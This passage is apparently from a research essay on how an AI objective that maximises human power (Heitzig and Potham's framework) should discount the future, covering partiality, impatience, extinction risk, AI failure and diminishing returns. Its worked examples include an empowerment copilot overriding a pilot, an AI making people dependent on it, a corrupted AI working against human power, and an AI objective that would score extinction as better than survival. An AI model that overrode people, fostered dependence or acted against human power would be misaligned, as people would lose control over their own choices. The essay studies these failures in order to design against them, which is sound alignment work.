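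The comparison with a lawyer fits the power objective badly. Heitzig and Potham's anonymity axiom prevents the AI from favouring its owner's children over a stranger's, even if the owner would like it to. A designer who overrides the owner's partiality among living people needs a further reason to defer to it between generations. The AI may also outlast the people who commissioned it, and those alive in 2150 will depend on it without having had any part in the decision.

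Much of the partiality that Mogensen defends is also optional. He thinks people may give their own welfare more weight than their descendants' but do not have to, and that morality permits much more favouritism towards closer kin than it requires. This permission protects people from moral demands that would take over their lives. The power objective gives the AI no interests of its own to protect, so at most the required partiality would apply to it unless people asked for more.

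Beard and Kaczmarek appeal to a wider range of special duties. People owe more to colleagues, fellow citizens and those they are uniquely placed to help, and such ties tend to weaken over time. But being uniquely placed to help can also be a reason to favour people in the distant future. For example, only people alive now can decide whether this decade's radioactive waste stays retrievable for people in 2300.

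Beard and Kaczmarek also stress that people can affect the future but not the past. The people of 2150 can therefore receive help from every generation between now and then, while people in need today can get help only from their contemporaries. An AI should include that later help in its forecast of P for 2150 rather than treat it as a reason to favour the present through a discount.

Even if an AI inherited the permission, partiality would not lead to a constant rate. Parfit pointed out that people owe some concern to everyone and extra concern to their kin, and that only the extra concern fades with distance, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen applies this test to a constant rate of 1.5% a year, which gives people living 500 years from now a weight of 1/1,710. Anyone who accepts that rate should also rank a gain to one member of their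 own group above the same gain to 1,710 living strangers. He considers this excessive and suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. Humanity as a whole has no living strangers, but he thinks the limit should still hold, since it would apply if we discovered people on another planet.

A floor of this size greatly increases the total. With a yearly factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 years, a year's weight falls below 1/500 after 618 years. If the weight stays at 1/500 from then on and humanity lasts a million years, the remaining years add the weight of about 2,000 present years. Mogensen accepts that discounting for kinship may still require very great sacrifices from people today.

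Weights that fall towards a floor also violate T5, so partiality cannot justify the formula for L, which has a constant factor. It would justify a different formula, under which plans can reverse. Suppose, following Arrow, that each generation gives itself a weight of 1 and all later generations a weight of ½. A reserve can raise the next generation from 2 bits to 3, or grow for longer and raise the generation after that from 2 bits to 4. With η = 1, the first option reduces powerlessness by 1/8 and the second by 3/16. People today give both generations the same weight, so they prefer to let the reserve grow. When the next generation takes over, it gives its successors half the weight it gives itself, so it compares 1/8 with 3/32 and spends the reserve.

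Mogensen sees nothing irrational in this, because different people with different loyalties make the two decisions. Arrow treats it as a game between generations, which the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed in 1968. Each generation decides how much to pass on, knowing that the next will also favour itself. For a common type of utility function, the outcome looks as though a single planner had discounted at a constant rate, although no generation does so. Arrow regards this as a foundation for positive time preference.

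It may be a good prediction of what generations will do, but it gives an AI little reason to adopt the rate. The outcome arises because no generation can bind the next, even though each would like all later generations to be treated equally. An AI that manages the reserve throughout does not face that limit. Its designer must either centre the weights on whoever is alive, which brings back the reversal, or fix them at the date of deployment. Fixing them denies later generations the right to favour themselves, which was the justification for the weights.

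### Matching people's own impatience

Many people would rather have a benefit this year than next. A designer could set γ_r to match the rate at which people discount their own futures, so that the AI gives up their later options for present ones about as readily as they would. This would guard against an AI that has people save and never spend.

However, power stands in for people's actual goals mainly over long periods. Three people who want to open a bakery, sail round the world and study law need different things this afternoon, but good health, savings and free time will help them all over twenty years. The more weight an AI gives to the near future, the more its usefulness depends on the particular goals that the power objective leaves out. In a lunar-landing game that Du, Tiomkin and colleagues used in *AvE*, a copilot with too much weight on empowerment tended to override the pilot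 and hover. A craft in the air can reach more places in the next few seconds than one on the ground, but the pilot wanted to land. In a longer game with limited fuel, a safe landing would have kept more options open. Matching a high human discount rate could therefore undermine the reason for aiming at power. It may be better to use a model of what people want for short-term help and the power objective for the long term.

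Beard and Kaczmarek find in Ramsey a more general argument for deferring to people's impatience, which they call the "positivist" approach. A society's long-term interest rate depends on its marginal saver, the person who is indifferent between saving a little more and borrowing a little more. If social choices should respect actual preferences, a public discount rate has to include this person's time preference, whether or not it is ethically defensible.

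Pure time preference is hard to infer from behaviour. Arrow reports that the US government set a discount rate of 10% for public investments in 1972 and 7% in 1992, based on returns to corporations. Yet an investor who bought only short-term Treasury bills between 1889 and 1978 would have earned an average real return of 1%. A benefit fifty years away has a weight of less than 0.01 at a discount rate of 10% and 0.61 at 1%.

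These figures also have to be converted to pure rates. In Arrow's formula, the discount rate is the pure rate plus θ times the growth of consumption per person. He uses 1.5 for θ and 1.2% for growth, which multiply to 1.8%. A return of 7% then implies a pure rate of 5.2%, part of which is a reward for risk, and a return of 1% implies a pure rate of −0.8%. People can therefore appear very impatient or slightly more concerned with the future than with the present, depending on which return is taken to reflect their preferences. If an objective is designed to avoid inferring goals because behaviour is ambiguous, inferring its pure rate from returns would bring that ambiguity back.

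Even a reliable estimate would apply only within a lifetime. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) makes this point in terms of preference utilitarianism, the view that satisfying people's preferences is what matters. A person's wish to have something sooner may be irrational, but so are many other preferences that this view counts, such as caring whether a basketball team wins. A trade-off between generations involves different people, so no single person's preference covers both sides. The marginal saver's impatience shows how that saver wants to spread consumption over their own life. It does not justify giving less weight to the power of someone born in 2150, who has no influence on today's interest rates.

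The case for discounting within a lifetime isn't secure either. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) says the best justification for personal discounting is roughly that less of you will be around later to enjoy the benefit, because your psychological ties to your future self weaken. He argues that the standard version of this justification supports only a form of discounting that others can exploit. For example, a person whose preferences reverse as a date approaches may pay to exchange one plan for another and later pay again to change back.

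If a designer still wants to respect personal impatience, the power measure can already represent it through γ_h, the human's discount factor, which need not equal γ_r. With γ_h = 0.95 per year and ζ = 2, a goal that takes ten years to reach adds 0.36 times as much to a person's power as one they can reach immediately. Lowering γ_r as well would count the same impatience twice and apply it to people who may not share it.

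### Discounting as a computational device

Most AI systems that plan ahead use a discount factor for practical reasons, whatever their designers think about future generations. An AI cannot list every possible path through a large model. When the uncertainty parameter ρ is 1, it can instead calculate V = 2^(−L), the expected sum of discounted powerlessness, one state at a time:

V(now) = 2^(−ηP) + γ_r × (average of V over the possible next states).

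This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors. For the earlier path with 1, 2 and 3 bits, with η = 1 and γ_r = 0.9, the AI works backward from the last period's value of 0.125. The value at the middle period is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.3625, and the value at the first is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3625 = 0.826, the same total as before.

The method works just as well with γ_r = 1, which gives 0.125, 0.375 and 0.875. In a finite model that never returns to an earlier state, one backward pass is enough for any constant factor. The factor must be constant because otherwise the AI would also have to keep track of how far ahead each state lies.

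A discount factor γ_r below 1 helps when the model contains loops, as large models often do. The AI then starts with a guess for each state and updates all the guesses repeatedly, and each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ_r. Reducing that error to a hundredth takes 44 rounds at 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. At 1, the error is not guaranteed to shrink. Discounting also lets the AI limit how far it looks ahead, because at 0.99 the steps after the thousandth carry only about 0.004% of the total weight.

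These are good reasons to use a low discount factor on a slow computer, but a designer who chose 0.99 to save time should switch to 0.999 once better hardware makes it practical. We can't infer what people are owed from a rate that should change with the price of computing.

A related technical problem is that measures of empowerment can fail to distinguish better positions from worse ones over long horizons. In a grid world without chance events, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in a given number of steps. On an open 5-by-5 grid, an agent that may move to a neighbouring cell or stay put can reach 3 cells in one step from a corner (1.58 bits) and 5 from the centre (2.32 bits). Within eight steps it can reach all 25 cells from either place, so both have 4.64 bits. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training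 with Empowerment*, trained simulated agents to seek states from which they had a lot of control, before giving them a particular task. In the study's larger grid, empowerment over 32 steps was nearly the same everywhere.

Schneider and colleagues' remedy, discounted empowerment, adds up the values for all horizons, multiplying by a factor λ for each further step. Short horizons then keep the differences between states visible, while long ones still count. Agents with a single fixed horizon learned new tasks less efficiently when that horizon was too short or too long. The discounted version did well without horizon tuning, and the exact value of λ made little difference, so they used 0.95 throughout.

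This supports discounting inside the measure of present power but has no direct bearing on γ_r. Schneider and colleagues note that λ serves a different purpose from the factor by which a learning agent discounts later rewards. In Heitzig and Potham's objective, γ_h plays a similar role to λ. If each of the 25 cells is a possible goal, with γ_h = 0.9 and ζ = 2, a person in the corner has 3.55 bits and a person in the centre has 3.95, even though both can eventually reach every cell. This difference does not depend on how much weight the AI gives to next century.

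The insensitivity to λ is further evidence that λ is a technical setting. By contrast, lowering the AI's discount factor γ_r from 0.9 to 0.5 in the three-period example made the falling path rank above the steady one.

A low γ_r also produces a biased approximation, because it underweights late effects far more than early ones. In the radioactive-waste example, an AI with a factor of 0.99 would take away a distant generation's choice even if the designer had picked that factor only to save computing time. One remedy is for the AI to plan in detail over a shorter period and add an estimate of the power people will have afterward. Even a rough estimate can reflect a permanent loss of options, whereas a low γ_r would give that loss almost no weight.

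## Discounting for the chance that humanity does not survive

The risk of extinction is a reason to discount later power even if people count equally whenever they live. People in 2300 can use the options an AI preserves for them only if humanity still exists then. If the probability of extinction is a constant m per year, humanity survives for t years with probability (1 − m)^t. The expected value of power t years from now is therefore its value discounted by a factor of 1 − m per year. With m = 0.1%, power a thousand years from now has a weight of 0.37.

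### Survival as a discount factor

The same reasoning works for a single life. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), an introductory essay, gives the example of someone who has only a 60% chance of receiving a reward if they wait, and who should therefore value it at 60% of the same reward now. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) applied the idea to people who do not know how long they will live. For a whole society, the hazard must be one that ends everyone's options. When one person dies, others can still use the roads and libraries, so ordinary mortality is no reason to discount what society will have.

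The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds but discounted the future by 0.1% a year for the possibility of extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar position in *The Precipice* (2020), though he does not expect the risk to stay constant. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have been farming.

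A hazard also removes much of the difficulty with endless futures, because it can keep the expected total finite even with a pure rate of zero. If every year of survival has the same value and extinction has none, the expected total at m = 0.1% is 1/m, or 1,000 times the value of one year. The hazard looks like a better reason to set γ_r to 0.999 than any form of impatience. Whether it justifies that setting in a particular AI depends on what the AI's world model contains, what the AI can influence, and what value its objective assigns to extinction.

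### Counting the hazard once

L already averages over possible futures, so a hazard in the AI's world model should not also lower γ_r. If the model includes a yearly extinction chance m and the designer also sets γ_r to 1 − m, the objective counts the risk twice, and year t has weight (1 − m)^(2t). With m = 0.1%, the weight of power a thousand years away falls from 0.37 to 0.14, and the whole future is worth 500 present years instead of 1,000.

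The designer can also count the hazard twice when discounting a person's future goals. A person can attain a goal fifty years away only if humanity lasts that long. At m = 0.1%, this requirement multiplies the chance of success by 0.95 and, with ζ = 2, the goal's contribution to power by 0.90. If the model includes extinction, the AI has already made this adjustment, so the designer shouldn't also lower the human's discount factor γ_h to account for it.

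A designer can also make the opposite mistake and leave out the risk of extinction. Historical records contain no example of human extinction, so a world model learned from them may assign it zero probability. Lowering γ_r is a crude way to correct for this, and adding the risk to the model by hand is cleaner. Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to do this for the risk that the AI itself fails, in which the designer wraps the learned model in an outer model that adds the missing event. The same wrapper could add extinction, leaving γ_r free to express the designer's time preference.

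The two methods are not always equivalent. When the uncertainty parameter ρ is 1, the AI sums powerlessness within each possible future and averages the sums, and a hazard in the model can have the same effect as a factor in γ_r. When ρ is 2, the AI squares the sums before averaging them, so uncertainty about how long humanity survives affects the score in ways that no discount factor reproduces.

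### Hazards the AI can change

A discount factor is a fixed number, so an AI cannot improve its score by reducing the extinction risk it accounts for. This matters a great deal for engineered diseases, nuclear war and AI, where a capable system could raise or lower the risk, but not for a danger like an exploding star, which no action affects.

Suppose each year of survival is worth one unit and the hazard is 0.1% a year. The AI can halve the hazard permanently, or it can start a project that makes every year 10% more valuable but doubles the hazard. These are the expected totals under different designs:

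| Design | No change | Hazard halved | Hazard doubled, years worth 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in the model, γ_r = 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 550 |
| Hazard in the model, γ_r = 0.99 | 91.0 | 95.3 | 91.8 |
| Hazard fixed inside γ_r = 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

With a zero pure rate, halving the hazard doubles the total, so the AI would give up to almost half of each year's value to achieve it. With γ_r = 0.99, halving the hazard raises the total by only about 4.7%, because most of the additional years are so distant that they are heavily discounted. If the hazard is built into γ_r as a fixed number, halving the actual hazard doesn't change the total, so the AI would not give up any value to make humanity safer.

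The last column is more worrying. The first design rejects the project by a wide margin. The last design accepts it because it counts the project's extra value but not its extra risk. The design with γ_r = 0.99 also accepts it, narrowly, although its model describes the danger correctly. Modeling the hazard correctly is therefore not enough if a pure discount rate makes the AI nearly indifferent to losing the distant future.

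γ_r should include only the part of the hazard that neither the AI nor anyone it advises can affect. That part is probably tiny. Ord estimates the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which corresponds to a yearly factor of about 0.999999 and a half-life of nearly 700,000 years. Some of this risk may not qualify either, because people can deflect an asteroid if they see it early enough.

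### What extinction scores

The calculations so far assume that a year of survival adds something to the total and a year of extinction adds nothing. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, however, every added period lowers L, and the sum stops when the model reaches a final state. Their 2025 version likewise gives the AI a negative reward in every state. The consequence for extinction follows from the published formula, but Heitzig and Potham do not state it.

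For a single person with η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, having one bit of power forever adds 0.5 per step before discounting, so the sum is 0.5/0.01 = 50 and L = −log₂ 50 ≈ −5.6. If the future ends after one step, the sum is 0.5 and L = +1, so the AI would prefer the ending by more than 6 bits. It would prefer the ending by the same margin if the person had more power. With 20 bits forever, L ≈ 13.4, but with 20 bits for one step and nothing afterwards, L = 20.

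Heitzig and Potham have the AI choose at random, with probabilities that favour better scores, to limit the damage if the power measure is flawed. This randomness does not help either. A parameter β_r sets how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. At β_r = 5, the final value in their 2025 experiments, the odds in favour of the ending would be (50/0.5)⁵, or ten billion to one.

Extending the model past extinction isn't enough by itself. If the sum over people inside P leaves out the dead, it is zero once everyone has died. P is then infinite, and each time step in an empty world carries no penalty.

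As with a zero rate, the remedy is to keep scoring the years after people are gone, here by representing extinction as a lasting state in which people remain in the sum with zero bits. In the example, one step at one bit followed by zero bits forever gives 0.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.5, so L ≈ −6.6. This is one bit below the −5.6 for survival, and the order is now right. (If the model may not return to a state, it needs a separate extinct state for each step up to a common end date.)

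Heitzig and Potham use the same approach in their 2025 paper for a smaller case, in which a robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, and so some power, but a person in a coma can attain only the single goal of staying alive, so their power is zero bits in every later step. For someone who can otherwise attain about 100 goals, with γ_r = 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it in any one step is below roughly one in a million. The exact limit is even lower and depends on how reliably the person could bring about the coma if they wanted it. If the model ended at the coma, the robot would provide the pill however likely the person was to take it.

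In another example from that paper, a robot opens boxes of switches, some of which destroy the world. Heitzig and Potham reason that as the destructive switches become more common, the expected loss of power from destruction eventually outweighs the gain from opening another box. This is right if the destroyed world continues as a state with little power, but the formula gives the opposite conclusion if destruction ends the sum.

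With the lasting state in place, survival discounting works as intended. Each step carries a penalty of 1 after extinction and 2^(−ηP) before it, so each step of survival reduces the penalty by 1 − 2^(−ηP). With η = 1, this reduction is 0.5 at one bit of power and 0.999 at ten bits. These reductions correspond to the yearly values in the table above. They are positive while people have power and zero after extinction, and the AI weights them by the chance of survival.

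A world in which people are alive but have zero bits of power also scores zero, so the repaired objective is indifferent between extinction and survival in which people have no choices. Someone who thinks that life has value even then could score extinction below zero bits, but this is a moral judgement that does not follow from the measure of power.

The repair needs more care when there are many people. With ξ = 1, eight people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of −log₂(8 × ¼) = −1, so an extinct state with P = 0 would still score higher than their survival. For 8 billion people with 10 bits each, P is about −23. The extinct state therefore has to count everyone who died as having zero bits, which gives −3 for the eight people and about −33 for the 8 billion. The problem can return if the population grows. Sixteen people with half a bit each have an aggregate power of about −3.5,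 which is worse than extinction if the extinct state counts only eight people. A cautious designer would base the extinct state on the largest population in any path in the model.

Random choice also becomes a danger. At one bit, summed powerlessness is only twice as high under extinction as under survival, so with β_r = 5 the odds favor survival by about 31 to 1, and the AI would pick extinction about 3% of the time. At ten bits the odds are around 10¹⁵ to 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could use a low β_r when it estimates the value of its plans, to allow for its own later mistakes, and a higher one when it acts. For irreversible choices that seems a minimum, and a firm prohibition may be safer than any value of β_r.

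### When nobody knows the hazard

A constant m assumes that the designer knows the hazard, which nobody does. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year, the AI should average the chances of survival rather than the hazards. After 500 years, humanity survives with probability 0.61 at the lower hazard and 0.00004 at the higher one, for an average of 0.30. Averaging the hazards instead gives 1.05% a year, which sets γ_r to 0.9895 and puts the chance of surviving 500 years at 0.005, about sixty times too low.

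The equivalent rate in this table is the constant yearly hazard that would produce the same chance of survival:

| Years ahead | Chance of survival | Equivalent yearly rate | Chance that the hazard is 2%, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.05% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.65% | 13% |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.24% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.17% | practically none |

The discount rate falls over time even though both possible hazards are constant. Humanity would probably not survive 500 years under the higher hazard, so almost all the expected power at that date comes from the lower-hazard case. With a zero pure rate and equally valuable years, the expected total is the average of 1,000 and 50, or 525 years. Using the average hazard instead would give only 95 years.

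Weitzman (1998) reached the corresponding conclusion about money in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. He was uncertain about the future return on capital rather than the risk of extinction, but both calculations average discount factors across the possible rates, so the effective rate approaches the lowest of those rates over time.

Considering only two possible hazards is a simplification. *Hyperbolic discounting* recounts Peter Sozou's 1998 proposal that the unknown hazard could follow an exponential distribution, in which lower hazards are more likely than higher ones and values near zero are possible. If the average hazard is k, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt), a hyperbola that falls much more slowly than the usual exponential curve. With k = 1%, the weight after a thousand years is 0.09, about 2,000 times the 0.000045 that a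 known hazard of 1% would give.

Such a distribution makes the total infinite again, because the sum of 1/(1 + kt) over all years grows without limit. The chance that the hazard is close to zero makes humanity's expected lifespan infinite. With k = 1%, the total is about 240 years' worth of value if the count stops after a thousand years and about 920 if it stops after a million. The end date would matter less if the designer could rule out hazards below some minimum, but no historical record could establish one. An uncertain hazard therefore reduces the weight of the distant future less than a known hazard does, and a designer who wants a finite total may have to admit that it is finite only because of a modelling choice.

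No constant γ_r can reproduce these weights, but Heitzig and Potham's axiom of prefix independence requires a constant factor. The hazard should therefore be an unknown quantity in the world model, and the state should include the AI's current beliefs about it. A schedule of falling rates that restarted every year would lead an AI to reverse its own plans, but updating its beliefs on evidence need not cause such reversals.

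### Failure of the AI itself

An AI can also stop working while people carry on. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham propose that the AI should assume a chance δ at every step of becoming defunct, temporarily or for good, and doing nothing from then on. This is meant to discourage plans that leave people too dependent on it. They set δ above 1 − γ_r without explaining that limit, but a small example suggests a reason for it.

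Suppose an AI can either do everything for one person or teach the person to manage alone. If it does everything, the person has 3 bits of power while the AI works and 0 bits once it fails for good. If it teaches, the person has 2 bits whether or not the AI fails. The AI prefers the plan with the lower sum. With η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, teaching has a sum of 0.25/0.01 = 25. If the AI assumes that it will never fail, doing everything has a sum of 12.5, so the AI chooses that. If it assumes a failure rate of 1% a year, the sum for doing everything rises to 56, so it teaches.

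The plans tie at δ = (1 − γ_r)/(6γ_r), which is 0.17% for γ_r = 0.99 and 1.9% for γ_r = 0.9. An AI that discounts more heavily prepares people for its absence only at a higher failure rate, because a rare failure will usually happen beyond its horizon. Requiring δ to exceed 1 − γ_r keeps the expected time of failure within that horizon. The factor of 6 is specific to this example. The required δ would be higher if dependence brought larger gains while the AI worked.

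If the designer included the failure rate in γ_r instead, the AI would make people dependent on it. The first plan gives people more power at every step until the failure, and the discount would reduce the weight on the years after it, when they need their own skills. Unlike extinction, an AI failure leaves people alive whose power still matters.

Heitzig and Potham also consider an AI that turns against human power. In their model, a corruption flag has a small chance δ′ at each step of switching on permanently. While the flag is on, the AI reverses the sign of P, so it forecasts that its corrupted self will work to reduce human power. When the calculation passes from the uncorrupted state to a corrupted one, it also reverses the sign of L to convert the corrupted AI's score back into the original one.

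Taken literally, that last step gives the wrong ranking over long horizons. Suppose the corrupted AI would hold one person at 0 bits forever. Reversing P leaves it at 0, so with γ_r = 0.99 the corrupted score is −6.6, and reversing this gives +6.6. One bit forever without corruption scores only −5.6, so the AI would rate being corrupted as better. This happens because L contains a large negative term for the length of the future, and reversing the score makes that term positive. It would be safer to use the reversed objective only to predict what a corrupted AI would do, and to score the results with the ordinary L, which gives −6.6 here.

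### Whether the danger will pass

The weight of the distant future depends on whether extinction risk stays at its present level. Ord argues that humanity entered an unusually dangerous period when it acquired the power to destroy itself, and that it could reach lasting safety by bringing the risk under control. He also thinks that a high level of risk cannot last, because people will either reduce it or eventually be killed by it. If humanity survives for very long, then, the risk almost certainly fell.

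Others expect the hazard to persist. People will still know how to build nuclear weapons, and keeping dangerous AI systems in check may take permanent effort. New technologies keep creating dangers that earlier generations could not have foreseen, and these technologies tend to become cheaper, which gives more people the means to do great harm. A safe period would have to withstand all of these threats for thousands of years. Treaties and institutions have reduced some risks before, but few have lasted more than a few centuries.

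The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose each century of survival is worth one unit and the risk is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, this is 4 units, and removing all of this century's risk raises it to 5. If r is 2%, removing this century's risk raises it from 49 to 50. The gain is one unit in both cases. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove this century, but it also shortens the expected future that removing it protects, and the two effects cancel exactly.

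If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century afterwards, removing this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries humanity survives from 8,000 to 10,000. That gain is 2,000 times what it would be if the risk stayed at 20%. People who justify great sacrifices for safety by pointing to a high present risk therefore also need the premise that the risk will soon fall very low and stay there. Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments establish this.

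This result is consistent with the earlier table, where halving the hazard doubled the value of the future, because the reduction in the table was permanent. Removing the hazard for a single year would add only one year's value. For an AI that protects human power, whether a reduction in the hazard is temporary or lasting may matter more than the hazard's initial size. The AI can act on that difference only if its model includes the hazard at each date.

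Thorstad works out what follows if the risk persists, but this doesn't show that anyone should be confident it will. Someone might give 99% probability to a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, which implies an expected lifespan of 10,000 years, and 1% to a hazard that soon falls to 1 in 100 million a year. The second possibility adds a million years to humanity's overall expected lifespan, while the first adds only 9,900. To keep the overall figure near 10,000 years, this person would need to give lasting safety a probability well below 1 in 10,000. Such confidence about the remote future is hard to defend, because it requires ruling out every route to safety, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

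It is also uncomfortable to let a 1% possibility account for nearly all the value of the future. The evidence for the figure of 1 in 100 million is not comparable to the evidence about present dangers, and a designer could reasonably want an AI's conduct not to depend on it. But a discount factor is a poor way to address this worry about acting on small probabilities, because it also reduces the weight of later power in the futures where survival is likely.

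Both sides of the dispute end up with low rates. The persistent hazard of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a yearly factor of 0.9999, and a chance of lasting safety pushes the equivalent rate lower over time. A factor of 0.99 would need a constant hazard of 1% a year, which would give humanity a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving the next thousand years. Someone who expects a hazard that high should want the AI to work on reducing it, but the AI has no reason to do so if the hazard is part of its discount factor.

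## Discounting because extra power matters less to the powerful

Growth in human power can support a much higher discount rate than extinction risk, which supports only a low one. If people in 2100 have far more power than people today, one more bit will probably matter less to them. An AI could then favour the present without giving anyone less weight for living later. Economists have made this argument about money since the 1920s, and most of it applies to power. If people lose power over time, the same argument is a reason to favour the future.

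### The Ramsey rule

Arrow converted market returns into pure rates with a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = pure rate + θ × growth rate of consumption per person

Here θ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With θ = 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and with θ = 2 it is worth a quarter as much. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, so with θ = 1 and no pure time preference, the weight of a later pound halves about every 35 years.

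The textbook chapter *The Ramsey Rule* presents this as the main argument for a positive discount rate. When people in a growing economy invest for the future, poorer people give something up for richer ones, so anyone who dislikes inequality will want a high return in exchange. Lee, McKitrick and Stengos (2023) used the rule to estimate an implied pure rate of about 1.6% for the years after 1980.

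### The rule for bits of power

In Heitzig and Potham's objective, a moment with aggregate power P has the value −2^(−ηP). One extra bit raises that value by

2^(−ηP) × (1 − 2^(−η))

The second factor is the same at every level of power, while the first shrinks as P grows. If P rises by g bits a year, the gain from one extra bit after t years is 2^(−ηgt) times the gain today, which is the same as e^(−η × ln 2 × g × t). Adding the pure rate gives the counterpart of the Ramsey rule:

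effective discount rate = δ + η × ln 2 × g

In their 2025 grid-world experiment, Heitzig and Potham set η to 1.1. With that value and δ = 0, the rule gives:

| Yearly change in P | Effective rate | Weight of one bit after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 bits | +7.6% | 0.47 | 0.022 |
| none | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 bits | −7.6% | 2.1 | 45 |

If power rises by 0.1 bits a year, the effective number of attainable goals doubles every decade, and the weight of an extra bit halves about every nine years. If power falls at the same speed, the weight doubles about every nine years. With γ_r = 0.99, losing just one bit every 76 years is enough to offset the impatience and bring the effective discount rate to zero.

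Heitzig and Potham wanted η to be above 1 so that the AI would not trade present power against later power too freely. Suppose two people each have 1 bit of power in one period and 2 bits in the other. They can take turns having 2 bits, or both can have 1 bit in the first period and 2 in the second. With ξ = 1, γ_r = 1 and η = 1, total powerlessness is 1.5 either way. With η = 1.1, it is 1.457 if they take turns and 1.467 if they don't, so the AI slightly prefers taking turns, which keeps powerlessness equal across the two periods.

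The size of g depends on how resources turn into power. If the number of attainable goals is proportional to income, 2% growth adds 0.029 bits a year and the effective rate is 2.2%. But Heitzig and Potham also find it plausible that the number of bits is proportional to money, when people can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. Someone with 100 bits then gains 2 bits a year from the same 2% growth. The effective rate is 152%, so a bit one year away has a weight of only 0.22, and the choice between a γ_r of 0.99 and one of 0.999 hardly matters. A designer should therefore check how fast P grows in the AI's world model before settling on η.

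None of these rates discounts for time itself. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, says that the economic case for discounting uses time as a proxy for growth and the falling value of extra consumption, and that time is a poor proxy over long and uncertain periods. The power objective doesn't need the proxy, because it responds to P directly. Suppose a designer expects growth of 0.1 bits a year and lowers γ_r to 0.927 to allow for it. If the growth happens, the AI counts it twice and discounts at 15% a year. If power falls by 0.1 bits a year instead, the two effects cancel, and the AI values a bit for the impoverished people of fifty years from now the same as a bit today, when it should value the future bit 45 times as much.

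### Reasons to think the value diminishes

A person's first few options usually matter most, and the logarithm in the power measure already reflects this. Going from one job offer to two adds a whole bit of power, while going from a thousand to a thousand and one adds 0.0014 bits.

The measure also allows for people choosing less reliably from longer menus, as they do in a model by Heitzig and Potham. For one moderate level of reliability, a menu of 19 options gives 2.4 bits and a menu of 100 gives only 1.5. These are good reasons to count bits rather than options, but not to value each further bit less than the one before.

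Heitzig and Potham's axioms don't settle that question either. They allow the value of a moment to be −2^(−ηP), to be proportional to P, or to rise faster and faster as P grows. If value is proportional to P, growth has no effect and the effective rate is δ. If value accelerates, growth makes later bits count for more. Heitzig and Potham choose the form with diminishing value because they want the AI to even out power over time, which is a moral judgement.

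The best support for that judgement is the case where people lose their last choice. If value were proportional to P, the AI would reduce people from 1 bit to 0 for a year to raise them from 100 bits to 102 in another year. This looks wrong, because people without any choice are at the mercy of whoever decides for them, while people with 100 bits would hardly notice two more. Heitzig and Potham connect protecting people's last choice with the idea of minimal individual rights, which no gain to others should override.

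Their formula gives only part of that protection. They prove that when k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for one person's loss of their last bit. With ξ = 1, the guarantee holds only for gains to one other person. If two others each go from 1 bit to slightly more than 2, their gain outweighs the loss. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to 8 billion others would take a ξ of about 33.

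The same limit applies over time, with η in place of ξ. At η = 1.1, no gain in a single later year can compensate for a year with no choice, but gains in two later years can, if each year rises from 1 bit to a little over 2.1. Someone who believes in a right to a minimum of choice should add it as a constraint, because under any finite η, enough gains in other years can outweigh its loss.

### Reasons to think it does not

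Some power is positional, meaning that it consists in having more than a rival. If two candidates for an office both double their campaign budgets, neither is more likely to win. An extra advantage may then be worth as much in a rich society as in a poor one. Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for much of this, because it counts a person's chance of success given what others do, so doubling both budgets adds no bits. The objection therefore mainly affects the estimate of g, the growth rate of power. A designer who estimated g from incomes or better technology would overestimate it and discount too much. Heitzig and Potham say they have not yet studied people's ability to affect one another's power, so it is unclear how well the measure handles more complicated rivalries.

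Thresholds are a more direct challenge. Suppose people can hold their government to account only once they have 5 bits of power, because with less they lack the time, information and contacts to organise. Going from 4 bits to 5 would then matter more than going from 0 to 1, but with η = 1.1 the formula gives it about a twentieth as much weight. In a society moving from 2 bits towards 5, the value of an extra bit would rise as people gained power, so the effective rate should be negative. One reply is that crossing such a threshold makes many new goals attainable, so it should appear as a jump in bits. This works for practical obstacles, but not if self-government has value beyond the goals it makes possible.

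A resource can also have increasing returns, so that each additional unit adds more bits than the last. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that divides M units between two people, where m units give a person f(m) bits. With ξ = η = 1, the AI looks for the split with the lowest value of

2^(−f(m)) + 2^(−f(M − m))

If f is a straight line, or flattens as m grows, an equal split is best. But if f(m) = m² and M = 1, an equal split gives a total of 2 × 2^(−1/4) = 1.68, while giving everything to one person gives 2⁻¹ + 1 = 1.5. The AI prefers the lower total, so it leaves one person with nothing despite its aversion to inequality. With f(m) = m² + 0.1 log m, it gives about 14% to one person and the rest to the other.

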